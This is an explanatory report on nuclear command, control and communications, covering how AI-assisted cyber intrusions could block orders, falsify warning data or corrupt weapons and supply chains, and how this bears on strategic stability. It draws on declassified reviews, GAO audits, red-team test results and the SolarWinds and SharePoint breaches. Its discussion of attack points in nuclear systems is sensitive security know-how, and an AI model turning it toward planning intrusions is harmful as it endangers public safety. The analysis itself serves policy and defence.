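# AI, cyber vulnerabilities of nuclear command and control, and strategic stability

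## Nuclear command, early warning and stability

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors, command posts and links through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states needs some version of it, because a threat to retaliate has little credibility unless the state can detect an attack and get an order through afterwards. Much of NC3 now runs on computers, which exposes it to intruders, who increasingly have AI systems to help them find a way in. An intruder might try to cause a launch directly, but could also cut off a leader's information, mislead the leader, or frighten them into acting early.

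The American system is by far the best documented, and most published analysis leans on it.

### The parts of the system

*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) divides the US system into four parts: sensors, command posts, communications, and the weapons with their crews.

The sensors are mainly infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after liftoff, and large ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain, which track the missile later in its flight. Command posts include a war room in the Pentagon, the headquarters of Strategic Command (which is responsible for US nuclear forces) near Omaha, and aircraft that can take over if an attack destroys the buildings. Communications run over telephone lines, undersea cables, hardened satellites and radio, and some of the infrastructure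 is commercial. Submarines stay submerged to avoid detection, so aircraft trailing very long antennas send them low-frequency signals that penetrate seawater. The crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, at the end of the chain, must receive an order and confirm that it is genuine.

Nobody designed the nuclear command system as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate systems, spread across several services and commands. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that this count omits many ordinary military networks and sensors that also feed into the nuclear system, or could.

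### From a satellite's signal to a president's order

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a schedule for how a warning of Russian missiles would travel. The schedule is an unofficial reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command.

About a minute after a missile launch, a satellite detects the hot plume and sends the data to several warning centres at once. By minute 4, the teams there must report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and bring whichever advisers they can reach into a conference call. These steps take until about minute 9. The head of Strategic Command then has roughly one minute to describe the threat, set out the possible responses with their likely death tolls, and recommend one.

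The president has from minute 10 to minute 17 to decide. The president then tells the Pentagon war room which option to carry out and proves his or her identity with a code. The launch order, about half the length of a tweet, goes out by minute 20. Crews authenticate it, and US land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. Russian warheads start to explode on US territory between minutes 27 and 30. US submarines begin firing at around minute 35, and bombers reach their firing points hours later.

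US practice calls for warning data from two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. False alarms in 1979 and 1980 helped to entrench this precaution. But in Blair's timeline, the radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, so the president's briefing begins on satellite data alone and radar confirmation arrives while the president is already deliberating. If confirmation comes at minute 15, the president has about two minutes left to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risk, separately estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best.

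The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and advisers may give counsel but must then transmit the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Blair's *Loose Cannons* (2020) notes that even the defence secretary, who normally comes between the president and field commanders in the chain of command, has no role in the launch protocol.

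Other attacks would leave less time. Postol (2022) calculates that radar would give Russian leaders only seven or eight minutes' warning of missiles from US submarines. An Institute for Defense Analyses study of presidential decision time identifies an attack aimed at the national leadership as the most worrying case for the United States.

A president does not have to launch within the seven-minute window. Launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land, is one option. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists two others, which are to wait for the first explosions or to absorb the whole attack and then retaliate. The US government is deliberately unclear about which it would choose. The pressure to decide within seven minutes is therefore greatest for a leader who believes that the country will lose its missiles, or its means of commanding them, by waiting. Shanahan notes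 that leaders may have days or weeks in many other crises.

### Always and never

US doctrine requires nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never launch or detonate otherwise.

Several safeguards help ensure that nuclear weapons are never used without authorization. Most US weapons carry coded electronic locks, two people must act independently to carry out an order, and no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Each safeguard adds a delay or a dependency, and Hays observes that the designers of the locks wanted the delay. A lock that needs a code from higher command will stop a rogue crew, but it will also stop a loyal crew that has lost contact with its commanders.

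Measures that serve the "always" requirement have the opposite effect. A state can keep missiles ready to fire within minutes, or give lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, which is called predelegation. Britain's prime minister writes "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if all communications fail. These arrangements keep retaliation possible after a devastating attack by reducing how much anyone has to confirm at the time. Lindsay (2019) writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that weapons kept on a moment's notice are more likely to go off by mistake, while weapons disconnected from command and heavily safeguarded are more likely to be destroyed or disabled in a crisis.

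Nuclear weapons must always be usable when authorised and never be used otherwise. Cyber operations can undermine the first requirement by blocking orders and the second by forging them. Defending against one threat may also increase exposure to the other. If crews reject any message with the slightest irregularity, most forgeries will fail, but an attacker who can introduce small errors can stop genuine orders. Lindsay's usual remedy is redundancy in sensors, links and authentication methods, which costs money and gives staff more to reconcile. He also warns that more sophisticated digital systems fail in more complicated ways and have a larger attack surface, meaning more points at which an intruder could try to enter or influence them.

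### Stability and the paths to nuclear use

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce is the attempt to remove that ability by destroying or disabling an opponent's nuclear forces or the system that commands them. According to the National Security Archive (2019), US planners marked Soviet and then Chinese command centres and missile bases as "time urgent" targets almost as soon as those countries began to build nuclear weapons complexes. Command systems are targets because missiles that survive an attack are no use, at least for a while, if no order can reach them.

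Strategic stability, in the narrow sense, exists when no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. If both sides can retaliate whatever happens, neither gains much by striking first. Stability weakens when weapons become good at destroying other weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces* that one missile carrying several independently aimed warheads can destroy missiles in as many as ten silos, so the owner of the silos may come under pressure to fire before losing them. Shanahan argues that if AI could reliably find submarines and mobile launchers, states could lose confidence in their ability to retaliate, which can itself increase the incentive to strike first. That incentive depends on what leaders believe about their forces, even if they are mistaken.

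A war could still begin while strategic stability in this sense held, because nuclear weapons could be used without an incentive to strike first. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) distinguishes three paths to nuclear use.

- **Deliberate use** is part of a state's strategy. For much of the Cold War the United States expected to need nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet conventional invasion of Western Europe, and planned accordingly.
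- **Inadvertent escalation** is also a choice, but one that grows out of operations not meant to provoke it. A state might bomb an air base to win a conventional war, for instance, while its opponent takes the raid for the opening of an attack on its nuclear forces and fires.
- **Accidental use** is use that no authorised leader chose, perhaps because of a failed safety mechanism or a misunderstood order. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Had a crew acted on it, the result would have been accidental use.

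A nuclear launch ordered in response to a false warning does not fit these categories well. People often call the result an accidental war, even though an authorised leader would have chosen to launch, based on bad information. If the false warning came from an intrusion that nobody meant to lead to nuclear war, "inadvertent escalation" is a better label.

### What an intruder needs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware, configuration or procedure that an intruder could use, and an exploit is a working means of using it. Neither helps an intruder much without access, which is a foothold in the target system or a path to it. For example, a radar station's computer might mishandle a certain kind of message. That flaw is a vulnerability, and a program that takes over the computer by sending such a message is an exploit. If the station has no connection to outside networks, the intruder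 can't use the program without finding another route, perhaps through a supplier or a maintenance worker.

Much of the sceptics' argument concerns the difficulty of gaining access. Lindsay thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate an opponent's NC3, but he stresses how hard it is to get in remotely and keep covert control. Almost every operation needs custom engineering and a good deal of intelligence about the target. An intruder also has to keep this access secret, because a defender who discovers it can cut it off.

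Once inside, an intruder can steal data, alter it or block it, with different consequences for nuclear command. Stealing a submarine's patrol schedule makes the submarine easier to hunt but leaves every system working, so the owner may never notice. Altering a radar track gives false information to people who may have only minutes to judge it. If an intruder blocks a link, the people at either end will notice the silence but may struggle to explain it, because a severed cable, a software fault and the first move of an attack can look alike for a time. Schneider considers attacks that exploit trust in data to degrade decisions the most likely to cause escalation.

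### How the nine states differ

The same intrusion would mean different things in different countries. Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 show how unlike the nine forces are.

| State | Warheads in military stockpile | Submarines | Warheads on high alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | established fleet | large share of the world total |
| United States | about 3,700 | established fleet | large share of the world total |
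| China | about 620 | six, with near-continuous patrols | possibly a few at times |
| France | about 290 | established fleet | a smaller number |
| United Kingdom | about 225 | four, at least one always on patrol | a smaller number |
| India | about 190 | occasional patrols | possibly a few at times |
| Pakistan | about 170 | sea-based weapons still in testing | none known |
| Israel | about 90 | undisclosed | none known |
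| North Korea | about 60 | sea-based weapons in development | none known |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high-alert ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. Those two states are the most exposed to the hurried sequence that Blair describes. China has long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so it could launch few of them quickly in response to a false alarm. That may be changing, because China is building an early-warning system and moving towards keeping its missiles on higher alert to protect its forces from a first strike. Submarines on patrol reduce the pressure to launch early because they are hard to find, but they still need to receive an order. A state with few warheads and no submarines at sea has more reason to fear that one successful operation could disarm it. In its 2022 nuclear law, which Schneider cites, North Korea threatens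 pre-emptive nuclear use if a fatal attack on important strategic targets appears to be on the horizon.

Who can order the use of nuclear weapons also varies by country. The president holds this power in the United States, Russia and France, and the prime minister holds it in Britain. India and Pakistan assign it to formal bodies, named in the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* as India's Nuclear Command Authority and Pakistan's National Command Authority. In China the decision rests with the top of the Communist Party's military leadership, and in North Korea with Kim Jong Un. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and publishes no rule on who can order their use.

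In all nine nuclear-armed states, someone would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons based on what the command system reported and how far they trusted it. An intrusion into that system, whether real or only suspected, could change the decision even if no weapon malfunctioned. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks could harass parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in ways that look like an attempt to disable it, possibly leading the target to blame the wrong country.

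## Where an intrusion could act on nuclear forces

An intruder inside a nuclear command system could block a genuine order, falsify the information that leaders and crews rely on, make a weapon fail, or cause an unauthorised launch or detonation. Which of these is feasible depends on where the intruder gets in. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018) lists 13 areas that might be open to attack, including weather data, submarine positioning, laboratories and the links between allied command centres.

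### From sensors to suppliers

Interference with a warning satellite or radar could create a false alarm or hide a real attack. According to Lindsay (2020), an attacker could aim directed energy at the sensor, or go through its communication links or the ground station that processes its signals. US practice calls for two independent sources, so an intruder who wanted to fake an attack convincingly would have to make both an infrared satellite and a radar show it, which would probably take two exploits and two separate routes in. But an intruder could weaken this check without defeating it, since compromising key parts of the US warning network would, according to Unal and Lewis, at least reduce confidence in two-source confirmation.

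Sensor data flow into processing centres, where software combines them into one picture. Schneider considers three ways to attack such a centre. An intruder could disable its electricity, cooling or security systems, but generators and manual workarounds should restore the centre fairly soon, so this would mainly help an attacker ready to strike during a short gap. Attacking the cables and radio links that feed the centre is harder and often requires physical access. Schneider thinks the third option, altering the data while the centre keeps running, is the most dangerous, because operators who discover one falsehood may come to distrust everything they see. The usual defence is software that discards a bad reading from one sensor by comparing it with the rest, but it is weaker here because it runs in the centre itself.

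In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider describes the problem from her own experience. In the early 2000s she was a junior watch officer in South Korea, responsible for calling the general if North Korean forces seemed to be coming south. When an alarming track appeared, a more experienced colleague would explain that few sensors were working at that hour and that they tended to malfunction in a particular way. She could then ignore that track and believe the rest of the screen. With so many sensors today, she says, she would have to believe everything or nothing.

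Disabling a command post could stop orders at their source. Command posts are few and have few connections, which Schneider regards as a conscious choice because it helps keep rogue officials from launching weapons. Having few connections also makes them hard to break into. An intruder would need to tap fibre-optic cable on the defender's soil or get within line of sight of encrypted radio or satellite relays. If the intruder succeeded, airborne command posts would be the main US backup.

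The links vary in how exposed they are. Anyone in range can intercept or jam a radio relay, but altering its messages also requires getting past the encryption. Satellite ground stations are often fixed, which makes them easier targets than a relay on a moving aircraft. Attacking a cable requires physical access, which is harder to get on home territory than on the seabed. Cutting one link achieves little if the order can travel by another. US planners use the term "thin line" for the minimum set of connections between the president and commanders that must survive any attack, including a nuclear one. Lin (2021), in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, suggests building an entirely independent backup for the thin line's core functions.

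In 2010, a badly installed circuit card had much the same effect as a blocked link. Launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about an hour. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, add that an intruder could cut the lines between rival governments, so that commanders who doubted a warning could not call the other side to check.

Bombers, submarines and missiles all depend on onboard computers. Lin gives the examples of an aircraft that cannot take off because its computers keep restarting, and one that cannot release its bomb. A small change to a program might make a stealth aircraft easier to see on radar, or a submarine noisier and easier to hunt. A submerged submarine is largely out of an intruder's reach, but it has to return to port. Unal and Lewis warn that the digital equipment used for maintenance there could let an intruder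 into its systems. The best backup is to have several kinds of delivery vehicle, because an exploit for a bomber's avionics would not work on a submarine, and an intruder would have to start again for each kind.

An attacker could get around many of these barriers by compromising a component supplier, because the owner would then install the altered part. Unal and Lewis explain that a chip altered during design or production could fail, corrupt data, or leak data while seeming to work normally. Most countries buy their chips on the world market. Debris from a North Korean rocket launched in 2012 included components from Britain, the United States and South Korea.

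The supply chain also includes the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads. The United States observes a moratorium on nuclear tests, so its scientists rely heavily on computer simulations to judge whether ageing warheads still work. Lin notes that someone could mislead these scientists by subtly altering the programs or databases. Altering the programs that control machine tools could make explosive components come out slightly misshapen, though inspectors would probably notice the defect.

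Schneider expects that a supply-chain attack affecting many weapons at once would take years to plan and carry out. She also thinks it is the cyberattack on weapons most likely to lead a state to use nuclear weapons deliberately, since a flaw shared across an arsenal could persuade a rival that it could strike first without retaliation. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer observe that a false but credible claim to have planted such a flaw could damage the owner's confidence in its weapons much as a real flaw would.

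### Why a launch is the hardest effect to cause

An intruder would need to do different things to achieve each of the four effects. To block an order, the intruder must close every route it could take, at the right moment. Falsified information must be consistent with what the victim can see from other sources. An intruder can plant a flaw in a weapon years in advance, but has little chance to test it in place, and a routine upgrade might remove it.

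Unauthorised use requires far more of an intruder. To get a US missile launched, the intruder would have to produce an order in the right form, authenticate it, deliver it over links the crew trusts, and have two people act on it. As a further safeguard, the US Navy requires a submarine that receives an order at an unexpected time to surface and validate it, according to Unal and Lewis.

War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* counts coded locks, known as permissive action links, among the first barriers on the weapons themselves. Lin describes sensing devices that prevent a nuclear explosion until the weapon has met the physical conditions of a real delivery, so a warhead in storage should not detonate even if its electronics malfunction. An intruder trying to set off a weapon needs every step to work, whereas someone trying to stop a genuine launch needs only one essential step to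 fail.

Few actors have both the means and the motive to cause a launch. Lindsay expects intrusions into NC3 to come mostly from other nuclear-armed states, which have strong intelligence services and can fall back on their own forces if the operation goes wrong. Such a state would rarely want its rival to launch missiles, since it might well be the target. A terrorist group might want a launch, but Lindsay doubts that non-state actors have much capability. Unal (2018) similarly writes in *Cyber Armageddon* that attacking nuclear weapons systems would take extraordinary, state-level capabilities.

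Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer judge a forged launch order less credible than the other scenarios they examined, though they think the risk may grow. They give more attention to theft, in which an intruder disables a base's security systems so that accomplices can take a weapon. They cite the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey as a precedent. Incirlik air base, where the United States stored nuclear weapons, lost power, and the authorities detained the base's Turkish commander on suspicion of involvement in the coup attempt.

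Several safeguards can still fail together if people neglect all of them for the same reason. In 2007 a US bomber flew across the country with six live nuclear warheads that everyone involved believed were somewhere else, because successive crews had skipped their checks or done them badly. An intrusion could also cause an accidental launch, and Lindsay lists a malfunction in the intruder's own software as one possible cause. Most of the published detail concerns American safeguards, so there is much less evidence to support confidence in Pakistan's or North Korea's. And an intruder who convinces a leader that missiles are on the way does not have to defeat any of these locks, because the resulting order would be genuine.

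### How the shape of the network matters

Schneider argues that the structure of the network determines how far an intrusion's damage spreads, and therefore which kind of nuclear use it encourages. In her account, a node is any connected element, such as a sensor, data centre, command post or bomber. A hub is a node with many links, and a path is a route from one node to another.

She draws on percolation theory, the mathematical study of how many nodes or links a network can lose before it breaks into disconnected parts. If ten radar stations report through a single centre, losing one station removes a tenth of the picture, but losing the centre removes all of it. If the stations can also pass data to one another and to several smaller centres, no single loss does as much damage. The second design costs more and is harder to control, so a state might reasonably prefer the first for something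 as sensitive as launch orders.

Schneider then adds the question of whether nuclear and conventional forces share the network, which specialists call entanglement. The combinations give four cells:

| | Few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems shared | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| Nuclear and conventional systems separate | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

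The reasoning turns on how certain an attacker can be, and it is easiest to follow with invented cases.

A state might send all its launch orders through one command post with two cables that carry nothing else (few hubs, separate systems). A rival that gained access to both cables would know exactly what it could cut off and what would follow. In a severe crisis, it might decide to cut off the post and strike first, which would be deliberate nuclear use.

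Suppose a state relies on one large data centre to track both enemy aircraft and enemy nuclear missiles. A rival disables the centre to win an air battle. The state can no longer track the missiles either, concludes that a nuclear strike is coming, and fires. This escalation is inadvertent because the rival intended only a conventional operation.

In the third case (many nodes, shared systems), hundreds of relays carry nuclear orders alongside ordinary military traffic. No single relay is a valuable target, but an intruder who garbles traffic at one could cause untraceable errors. These could lead to accidental use if they made a missile crew on high alert mistake a practice message for a real order.

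The last state has twelve small command posts, joined by cable, radio and satellite (many nodes, separate systems). An intruder who disables two of them achieves almost nothing. Because the posts serve only nuclear forces, an enemy fighting a conventional war has no reason to attack them. But the state needs twelve sets of equipment and twelve staffs it can trust.

### Many sensors, few processing centres

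A state can sit in several cells at once because parts of its system are structured differently. Schneider's main example is surveillance. For much of the nuclear age, missile warning depended on a handful of satellites that rarely did anything else. Losing a few would have been devastating, but nobody could have mistaken them for conventional targets. With digital data, many kinds of sensor now contribute to both nuclear warning and conventional operations, so an attacker would have to disable a large share of them, with a different exploit for each type, to blind the network.

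Analysing the sensor data with machine learning favours large, consolidated datasets, and therefore a small number of big processing centres. This concentration removes some of the resilience gained by spreading out the sensors. A network that could lose dozens of sensors and still function might fail after losing two of those centres.

Backup data centres help protect against the destruction of data, but in the Texas National Security Review interview Schneider points out that every extra copy is another place to break in. Backups protect less against falsification, because the system copies false data too.

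### Weaknesses in the framework

Schneider presents the four cells as hypotheses, which she builds from open sources. The actual layouts of nuclear networks are secret, so outsiders cannot reliably place a country in a cell. There is also no record of outcomes to check the hypotheses against. In the interview, she says no cyberattack has yet produced nuclear effects or led a state to use nuclear weapons.

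The mathematics applies imperfectly to intrusions, because intruders do not choose their targets at random. In the example of ten radar stations and one centre, a random failure hits the centre one time in eleven, but an attacker who knows the layout will go straight for it. The internet, Schneider's example of a resilient network, has the same weakness. Network scientists have found that it keeps working after losing a great many nodes at random, but breaks up much sooner if someone removes its best-connected hubs first. The claim that dense networks are inherently resilient therefore holds only if they have no hubs worth singling out. Schneider's argument about processing centres still stands, and this objection may strengthen it.

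Counting nodes can also mislead, because a single exploit could work on a dozen command posts that run the same software. Schneider acknowledges this risk for shared chips and satellite navigation. Lindsay recommends mixing different systems for the same reason, though he warns that they are much harder to integrate. Schneider's account of plentiful sensors also fits general surveillance better than the first minutes of a missile attack, when US leaders still depend on a few infrared satellites.

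It is less clear that each cell leads to the kind of nuclear use that Schneider assigns to it. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame with 580 players. The results suggested links between having a cyber exploit and inadvertent nuclear use, and between having a cyber vulnerability and accidental use. Both this paper and the 2026 article emphasise confidence and possibly misplaced certainty, but the 2026 article connects an attacker's certainty with deliberate use.

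Schneider's view of which path matters most seems to be changing. In her article, she concludes that inadvertent and accidental use are perhaps the more likely and more dangerous results of cyber operations. In the interview, she says that there are very few historical examples of wars that began in either way, and that she increasingly believes the danger lies in networks whose weak points an attacker can be sure of. On that view, the danger depends on what the attacker believes about the network, and an attacker with mistaken beliefs could be just as confident.

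## What audits and known breaches have shown

The layouts of nuclear networks are secret, so outsiders have to judge them mostly from the audits, test results and accidents that governments disclose. Nearly all of these disclosures are American. The published audits of NC3 contain almost nothing about hacking. Tests of how easily hackers can get into weapons have also been published, but they do not name the weapons.

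### The reviews of 1979 to 1981

In the late 1970s several parts of the US military examined whether a president's order would reach the nuclear forces during a war. Historians working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, described the results in a top-secret study, since declassified. *A Historical Study of Strategic Connectivity* (1982), President and the Bomb's online summary of that study, lists separate reviews by the Defense Science Board (a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon), Strategic Air Command (which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles) and the Navy. The reviewers concluded that a Soviet attack would quickly cripple the links between leaders and forces.

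*Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr, 2012) reports that the Defense Science Board judged in 1978 that a president in Washington could either command the forces until the warheads landed or try to escape, but not both. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) quotes a passage from the declassified history in which a 1979 Strategic Air Command task group described the warning and communications systems as "fragile". The group named three threats: electronic countermeasures such as jamming, sabotage, and electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can wreck electronics. A broader Pentagon review in 1981, known as the Wade study, found that the United States could not be sure its leaders would survive an attack or stay connected to their forces. That year the Joint Chiefs also studied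 launching while under attack, and rated the chance of carrying out such a launch as "low" for bombers, land-based missiles and submarines alike if the enemy hit the command links first.

The government responded mainly by spending more. Jimmy Carter raised spending on command and communications, and Ronald Reagan's budget for 1983 took it above $14.7 billion. According to Burr, Reagan had secretly made command systems his first priority but listed them fourth when he publicly announced his nuclear programme. Some repairs had already worked. Warning satellites detected about 60 percent of missile launches in 1978 and 96 percent in 1980.

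These reviews are limited evidence about hacking, because the reviewers were mostly concerned with nuclear explosions. The closest threats to computer intrusion that they considered were sabotage and electronic warfare. Burr also thinks it an open question whether the reviewers exaggerated what Soviet forces could do. But the reviews do show that the president depended on a small number of breakable links, which is a weakness whatever the cause of failure.

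After a series of false missile warnings, Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado that processed warning data. For GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the auditors worked mainly from documents, including material from three earlier reviews, and checked their account against Senate and Air Force investigations. They traced the November 1979 warning to test data that someone had fed into the live system by mistake, and two warnings in June 1980 to a faulty component in a communications computer.

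The auditors attributed the computer system's wider problems to poor management. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices had shared the work, with only one of the offices at NORAD, and the Joint Chiefs had required NORAD to use standard military computers that were inadequate for the job. NORAD built a separate test centre so that software would not have to be tested on the live system, and improved the error checks on outgoing messages. GAO later testified that the hardware fault was in a 46-cent chip, and that correcting it along with the test procedures and facilities had cost more than $16 million.

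The larger upgrades went slowly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Steady Steps in Strategic C3I* reports that several programmes for linking commanders to bombers and missiles had fallen behind schedule. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) records that after almost eight years, no phase of five projects to modernise the warning computers was in operation.

No intruder caused any of the NORAD failures. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that if such failures can happen by mistake, one has to assume that someone could also cause them on purpose. They qualify this heavily, adding that an attacker would need good intelligence, careful planning and a way to escape detection, and that NORAD did catch its own mistakes.

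### WarGames and NSDD-145

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager hacks into NORAD's computers and nearly starts a world war. After seeing it, Reagan described the plot to cabinet members and congressmen on 8 June 1983 and asked whether something like this could really happen. This account comes from MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, which takes the scene from a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. In Gartzke and Lindsay's version, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "allegedly" replied that the problem was "much worse than you think".

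Reagan ordered a series of reviews that led to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) of 17 September 1984. The directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens by noting that advances in microelectronics had made government more efficient but also brought "significant security challenges". It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, a leading part in securing government computers. The policy applied well beyond the military. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called it a positive step towards protecting sensitive information.

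The film seems to have helped produce NSDD-145, the first broad US policy on computer security. But NSDD-145 covers government information in general, and it offers no evidence that an outsider could have got into NORAD. The general's reply, if he gave it, is an anecdote about what one well-informed officer believed.

### The 2013 warning and the 2015 NC3 audit

The Defense Science Board returned to the subject in a 2013 report on advanced cyber threats to the whole military. It warned that "the adversary is in our networks" and that nearly every conceivable component in the Defense Department was connected to a network. The board found that the department had taken great care over the hardware of its weapons but less over the computers that support and run them. Its main complaint about nuclear forces was that most nuclear systems had never been assessed end to end against the most capable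 class of attacker. It wanted Strategic Command to be responsible for ensuring that NC3 would survive an attack of that kind.

Two years later, GAO published a short letter on NC3 itself, *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2015). The auditors reviewed seven programmes, including the software for planning nuclear strikes, satellite terminals for command posts and bombers, and a voice-conferencing system for the president and other senior leaders. They read budgets, contracts and the Pentagon's own assessments and interviewed officials, but described no attempt to break into any system.

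The auditors found that the programmes had made progress but that "known capability gaps or deficiencies remain". Congressional staff got the details in a classified briefing. Gartzke and Lindsay quote that phrase in their discussion of hacking NC3, where it can sound like an admission that hackers could get in. The public letter gives two examples, a delay of several years in satellite terminals for bombers and later upgrades that had no funding yet. It does not mention cyberattack. Some of the classified gaps may well concern it, but the published sentence does not show whether they do.

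Later audits had the same managerial focus. GAO's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2017) credited the Air Force with better oversight of NC3 but found that it had not yet turned to long-term needs and that four programmes were running on compressed schedules. The Pentagon's own 2014 reviews of the nuclear forces produced 247 detailed recommendations, of which 96 were still open when GAO checked on them for *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*.

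### What happened when testers attacked weapons

The most detailed public evidence of what an intruder could do comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). The auditors read reports of tests the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017, mostly on weapons still in development. In these tests, military teams acted as attackers. The auditors also interviewed the test organisations, the NSA and officials from nine weapons programmes.

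Nearly all the major programmes that the teams tested had weaknesses that could have stopped the weapon from carrying out its mission. Two testers got into one system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several found commercial software still using default passwords that anyone could look up online. One team put a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. A Pentagon test official objected that such times are a poor measure of security, since a determined attacker could spend months or years on the same target. GAO kept the nine-second example to illustrate how easy the team's task had been.

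The results on detection were arguably worse. One team worked inside a system for several weeks unnoticed, and another went unnoticed while deliberately making "noise". A third team briefly put a system out of action by rebooting it, but the operators suspected nothing because the system crashed so often. Elsewhere an alarm correctly detected the intruders, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. Known weaknesses did not always get fixed either. When testers returned to one system, its managers had corrected only one of 20 flaws from the previous assessment, which officials blamed on contractor error.

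Some programme officials dismissed the tests as unrealistic because the testers had received design information and access that an enemy would lack. The test organisations and the NSA replied that real attackers don't work to a deadline or a small budget. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had just 41 hours. The testers mainly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, and the tests did not cover counterfeit parts. Both sides seem to have a point. The testers had help, so their entry times are a poor guide to how long a foreign intelligence service would need, but the tests were also short and limited, so the number of flaws they found is a minimum.

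It is hard to say how much of this applies to nuclear command, because GAO withheld the names of the systems, and any number of them, or none, may have belonged to NC3. Their managers also had a chance to fix the flaws before the weapons entered service. The result that probably carries over best is that one system in the sample kept out remote attackers but failed against insiders and "near-siders", people without authorisation who can physically get to the equipment, such as a visitor touring a ship. An isolated nuclear system might perform about the same, since isolation blocks remote attacks but not the other two kinds. The operators who mistook an attack for a routine crash are also relevant, because missile crews who lose a link have to guess whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction.

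The Pentagon had issued or revised at least 15 policies on weapon cybersecurity since 2014, and Congress had required it to evaluate every weapon system by the end of 2019. GAO thought it was too early to say whether these measures were working. The new requirements applied mainly to new programmes, which would take years to reach the field, and GAO said the Pentagon had probably already built an entire generation of systems without adequately considering cybersecurity.

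### Fifty missiles in Wyoming

In 2010, a circuit-card fault at F.E. Warren Air Force Base cut launch crews off from 50 missiles, about a ninth of the US land-based force at the time. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford University, says in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* that no attacker was involved. He includes the incident because it shows what an attacker might achieve.

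That seems a fair use of the incident, within limits. It shows that a single small fault could cut off an entire squadron of missiles, but not that an outsider could have introduced the fault, which in this case required access to the equipment. Because the incident didn't involve a forged order, it provides evidence about whether the missiles would work when wanted, but almost none about whether someone could launch them without authority.

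### Breaches at the agency that makes the warheads

Intruders have twice broken into networks at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that builds and maintains US warheads. The Defense Department operates NC3 and the missiles, bombers and submarines, so neither intrusion was a breach of nuclear command.

The SolarWinds breach came to light in December 2020. Hackers had hidden malicious code in software from SolarWinds, a company whose customers included much of the US government. US officials believed that Russia had sponsored or at least tolerated the operation. The Energy Department said the code had reached only business networks and had not affected the "mission essential national security functions" of its National Nuclear Security Administration. The department disconnected all the software it had identified as vulnerable.

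Lin is wary of that assurance. He writes that many security specialists have found that organisations claiming to keep business and critical networks entirely separate often do not, and that human carelessness lets intruders cross even a physical gap. This is a reason to doubt such assurances in general, but Lin presents no evidence that the intruders crossed between networks in this case.

In July 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into organisations around the world, including the NNSA. The flaw affected servers that organisations ran themselves, and the Energy Department said its heavy use of Microsoft's cloud version had limited the damage to a very small number of systems. It did not publicly identify those systems. Press reports at the time said there was no known loss of classified information.

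Intruders are known to have reached the NNSA's business networks in 2020 and a few unnamed systems in 2025. Officials have not reported intrusions into the networks where the agency designs weapons or into its production machinery. Such access could still help a foreign intelligence service learn who works on what and which suppliers the agency uses, but it does not show whether the intruders wanted anything more than information.

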